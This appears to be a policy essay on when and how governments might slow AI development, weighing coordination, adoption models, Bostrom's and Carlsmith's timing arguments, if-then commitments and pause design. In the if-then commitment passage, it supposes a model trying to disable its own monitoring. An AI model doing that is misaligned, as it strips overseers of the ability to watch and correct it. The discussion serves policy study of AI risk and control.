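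The 80% figure has to cover both recognising a fast step in time and acting on it. If governments recognise 80% of fast steps but act on only 80% of those alarms, they respond to 64% of fast steps. Preparing then gains 2.76, less than the 3 from coordinating now. Present measures seem unlikely to reach even 80%, given how late METR's report on Anthropic came.

Coordination may also work less well if it starts late. If governments that wait for a warning can reduce the loss by only 20 instead of 30, preparing gains 1.98. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses which events and changes in AI development would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Preparation is therefore worth much more if it includes steps that keep later action possible, such as tracking chips, than if it consists mainly of plans.

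### What the example leaves out

The example has only two speeds and assumes that coordination is useless if the step is slow. It also uses a single loss of 100, although speed may cause more than one kind of harm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the costs of moving workers between jobs may rise with the speed of change, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing. It also warns that rapid change could briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to capture institutions. Coordination might reduce the first kind of harm while making the second worse.

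Several other omissions could change the answer:

- **Extinction.** If the loss includes human extinction, people may reasonably refuse to weigh it against ordinary costs on a single scale.
- **Influence on *p*.** Governments may change the speed by acting. A limit that lets unused compute accumulate could make a later step faster.
- **Who pays.** The people who bear the costs of a slowdown may not be the people it protects.
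- **Undoing a mistake.** The cost of 3 assumes that governments keep coordinating after the step turns out to be slow.

The last point matters most for choosing between acting and waiting. Suppose governments could coordinate now and stop once they knew the step was slow, losing only 1 if the start was unnecessary. Coordinating now would then gain 4.6, which is better than preparing. A limit with a firm expiry date may also keep options open, which is the usual argument for waiting. That depends largely on whether the limit would actually expire, and temporary regulations often don't.

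### Models of gradual adoption

Economists have studied a similar choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity across many sectors but might cause serious damage. Society learns about the possible damage over time, and some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology after adopting the new one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

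Suppose a sector gains 5 by adopting early but suffers an irreversible loss of 100 if the technology proves harmful. It should wait until the chance of harm falls below 5%. A sector with the same gain that would lose only 20 can adopt once the chance is below 25%. Sectors where mistakes do little damage therefore go first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, even though a better technology is usually a reason to hurry. This is because a society locked into a harmful technology suffers more as that technology becomes more powerful.

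These results depend on society learning about the danger simply by waiting. Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn mainly by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if people can still abandon the technology. Supporters of iterative deployment rely on the same reasoning.

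Both assumptions are partly true of AI. People will probably learn how chatbots affect schools by using them there, but releasing a superintelligence is not an acceptable way to find out whether it can be controlled. The models concern how fast society adopts a technology, and a developer can improve its systems in private without anybody adopting them. The models therefore support caution about access in risky fields more directly than they support limits on the pace of development.

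### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so any delay means more people die.

His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have about 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching kills everybody with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when:

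(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice is more realistic if people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Write *R* for the risk of catastrophe at the start, *s* for the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* for the present yearly death rate and *n* for the rate after a successful launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

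best delay = (1/*s*) × ln[*R*(*m* + *s*) / (*m* − *n*)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Risk left after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | No delay |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
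| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 1.0% |

The best delay is short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because researchers soon finish the most useful work. Long delays are worthwhile mainly when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Whenever some delay is worthwhile, the acceptable risk at launch depends on how fast safety is improving, not on the initial risk.

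In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay generally becomes longer if people care less about the distant future or value extra years less when they already have many. It becomes shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, or if society gives extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. His conclusions could change a great deal if humanity's survival matters for more than its effect on the lifespans of people alive now.

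### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the same trade-off in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by 40, the average number of years people have left to live, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year.

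If a starting risk of 20% falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of eight months with his death rate and about 11 years with Carlsmith's rate of 0.75%. Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. But for a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure seems much closer to the real death rate, so Bostrom's results are a weak argument against delays of that length.

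Carlsmith also gives substantial weight to future generations, and considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission. For humanity as a whole, the relevant downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. He puts that at about 0.1% a year, based on a risk of roughly 10% over a century from causes other than AI. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to the lives of people alive today.

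He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. The easiest work would come first, and the other dangers might grow in the meantime, for instance if AI made biological weapons easier to produce. He therefore disagrees with people who would lift a halt only after something close to proof of safety. If the risk from AI has fallen to 1% and another year would reduce it by only 0.05 percentage points, waiting may do more harm than good.

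This analysis assumes that a slowdown works perfectly and ends when it should. Carlsmith is more doubtful about real slowdowns, partly because algorithms would keep improving. At the rate he cites, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but he still considers international pauses of a few years much more feasible than pauses of several decades.

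Rivals may also find it harder to agree on when to continue than on when to stop. An American company could show its safety case to an American regulator and trust the regulator to keep trade secrets, but it would be much less willing to show the same evidence to an international body whose staff might pass its methods to China. Carlsmith concludes that restraint helps most when governments can restrict dangerous work while keeping safety research going, and have a workable way to approve the next system.

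### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a specific condition is met. For example, a company might promise that if a model tries to disable its monitoring, the company will stop using it for AI research until staff have found and fixed the cause. People who disagree about whether a model will do this can still agree on the rule, because those who expect no danger also expect that the rule will never apply.

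*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (2026), proposes a national version. It recommends first identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand attacks.

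This form of pacing would restrain recursive self-improvement and leave most other uses of AI alone. AI might spread faster, since more chips would be available to customers. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan argue that agreement on concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about how much acceleration is possible. They also fear that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as the ban on AI data centres that some politicians have proposed.

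The proposal's "if" condition is still largely undefined. It leaves open which activities a rule should cover and how long policymakers would have to decide. It also aims to "incentivize" companies to redirect their resources, which may not be enough to sway a company that expects to win the race by continuing. The outline is sensible, but it can't work as a trigger until somebody decides what to measure and who will monitor it.

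The threshold also determines how often governments will act unnecessarily. These three possibilities extend the earlier example, with *p* still at 20%:

| Trigger | Fast steps caught in time | False alarms in slow steps | Gain if coordination costs 3 | Gain if it costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 3.58 | 2.62 |
| Loose | 95% | 40% | 3.67 | 1.63 |

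When coordination imposes little burden, governments should tolerate many false alarms in order to miss very few fast steps, but they should wait for stronger evidence when the burden is heavy. They should therefore probably not use a single threshold for every measure. Weak evidence could trigger extra audits and faster reporting, while only strong evidence would allow officials to halt research.

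### Five tests for acting before the trigger

Until a threshold is crossed, the Institute for Progress researchers want policies that governments are unlikely to regret. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a policy should:

1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
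3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. Avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating new regulatory machinery that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third test makes preparation attractive even to people who think a fast step is very unlikely. In the example, governments should prepare only if *p* exceeds about 4%. If the preparations had enough other benefits to cover their cost of 0.5, that threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

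Some of the recommendations would clearly be useful at any speed of AI progress. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It also wants industry and government to build a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. Better cybersecurity and preparation for epidemics would be useful too.

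Better information would also give officials earlier warning. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use of a model. Developers would also periodically send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Officials cannot tell from an incident report how quickly research is accelerating, but they would receive it far sooner than they could see most benchmark trends.

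Other recommendations pass less clearly. One of the seven policy areas is to extend the American lead over China, partly by tightening chip controls and partly by ensuring that America has enough electricity and data centres. A reader of *Should we pace AI self-improvement* asked how this fitted with an effort to move companies away from building ever stronger models. Much of the tension disappears if the United States extends its lead by preventing theft and smuggling. But new American data centres could also speed up the loop, unless the government could already control what companies used them for.

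The tests can also help judge proposals that the Institute for Progress did not make. A 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor does fairly well on the second test, because companies could keep selling AI to customers, but less well on the third, because it would delay progress even if the danger proved small. An agreement to defer superintelligence for decades clearly fails the third test, and a single national project probably fails the fifth. These failures don't settle whether either proposal is right, since someone who thinks catastrophe is likely without drastic action has little reason to limit governments to policies with small downsides.

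### Slowing early or saving the slowdown

If governments can sustain only a short slowdown, they have to choose when to use it. Bostrom's answer is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. Like others who would save a slowdown for later, he expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers have an AGI-ready system to study. He expects the gains to be largest in the first weeks and months, then shrink as researchers solve the easier problems.

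Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and that each month of delay before AGI removes 1% of the remaining risk. After AGI, each month of delay removes 10% of the remaining risk for the first six months, 4% for the next twelve, and 1% after that. A year's slowdown before AGI would reduce the risk to 26.6%, while a year's slowdown afterwards would reduce it to 12.5%. Waiting until after AGI to slow down would be better even if there were only a one-in-four chance that governments would carry out the slowdown.

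The timing matters less with a longer slowdown. Governments that could sustain one for three years should first reserve 18 months for the period after AGI, where they would do the most good. On these numbers, the other 18 months would do as much good before AGI as after it.

Bostrom also finds that in many of his scenarios people should speed up the approach to AGI to reach those productive months sooner. This is the most questionable part of his advice, because it works only if developers then stop. If they immediately use the first AGI to build its successor, acceleration brings the danger forward and researchers never get their period of study. Developers are more likely to miss the stopping point when progress is fast. If a new generation arrives every month and officials need three months to recognise AGI, developers will be three generations past the point where they were meant to stop.

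The risks of a pause also depend on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks it is safest for a leading developer to pause while it is ahead, because that needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but an exemption for national security might move the most dangerous work into secret military projects. An international ban would be the most likely to become permanent because it would be the hardest to escape.

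Governments could tighten limits in stages instead of stopping AI progress completely. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* that pauses do not maximise time at the most critical levels of capability. He proposes adjustable limits on the compute used for AI research and a deployment tax that depends on capability. Governments could then slow progress a little at first and much more as AI approached the dangerous range. But somebody would have to judge where that range begins, probably with measures as uncertain as the present ones.

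Carlsmith similarly doubts that one large pause is the right model. He would have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and use the most capable systems they can make safe to help meet the next one. Development would then slow most where safety research was furthest behind, and governments would not have to predict the best time to slow down years in advance.

Tests could guide these decisions if governments were willing to follow the results. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and its chance of failing a test equals that risk. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%, leaving aside any safety work done in between. Even a crude test is therefore very informative when people know almost nothing, but most people would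 consider a 20% risk far too high to launch the system.

A pause also needs a rule for ending it. Bostrom warns of endless postponement, like that of a swimmer who always intends to enter cold water in another minute. When the launch date arrives, officials may find reasons to wait, and their successors may find new ones. Carlsmith's comparison offers a better stopping rule than a fixed date or a demand for certainty, because officials would extend the pause only while another year of research reduces the risk by more than waiting increases other risks. They would have to estimate both effects, and to publish the estimates if they expected anyone to trust their decision.
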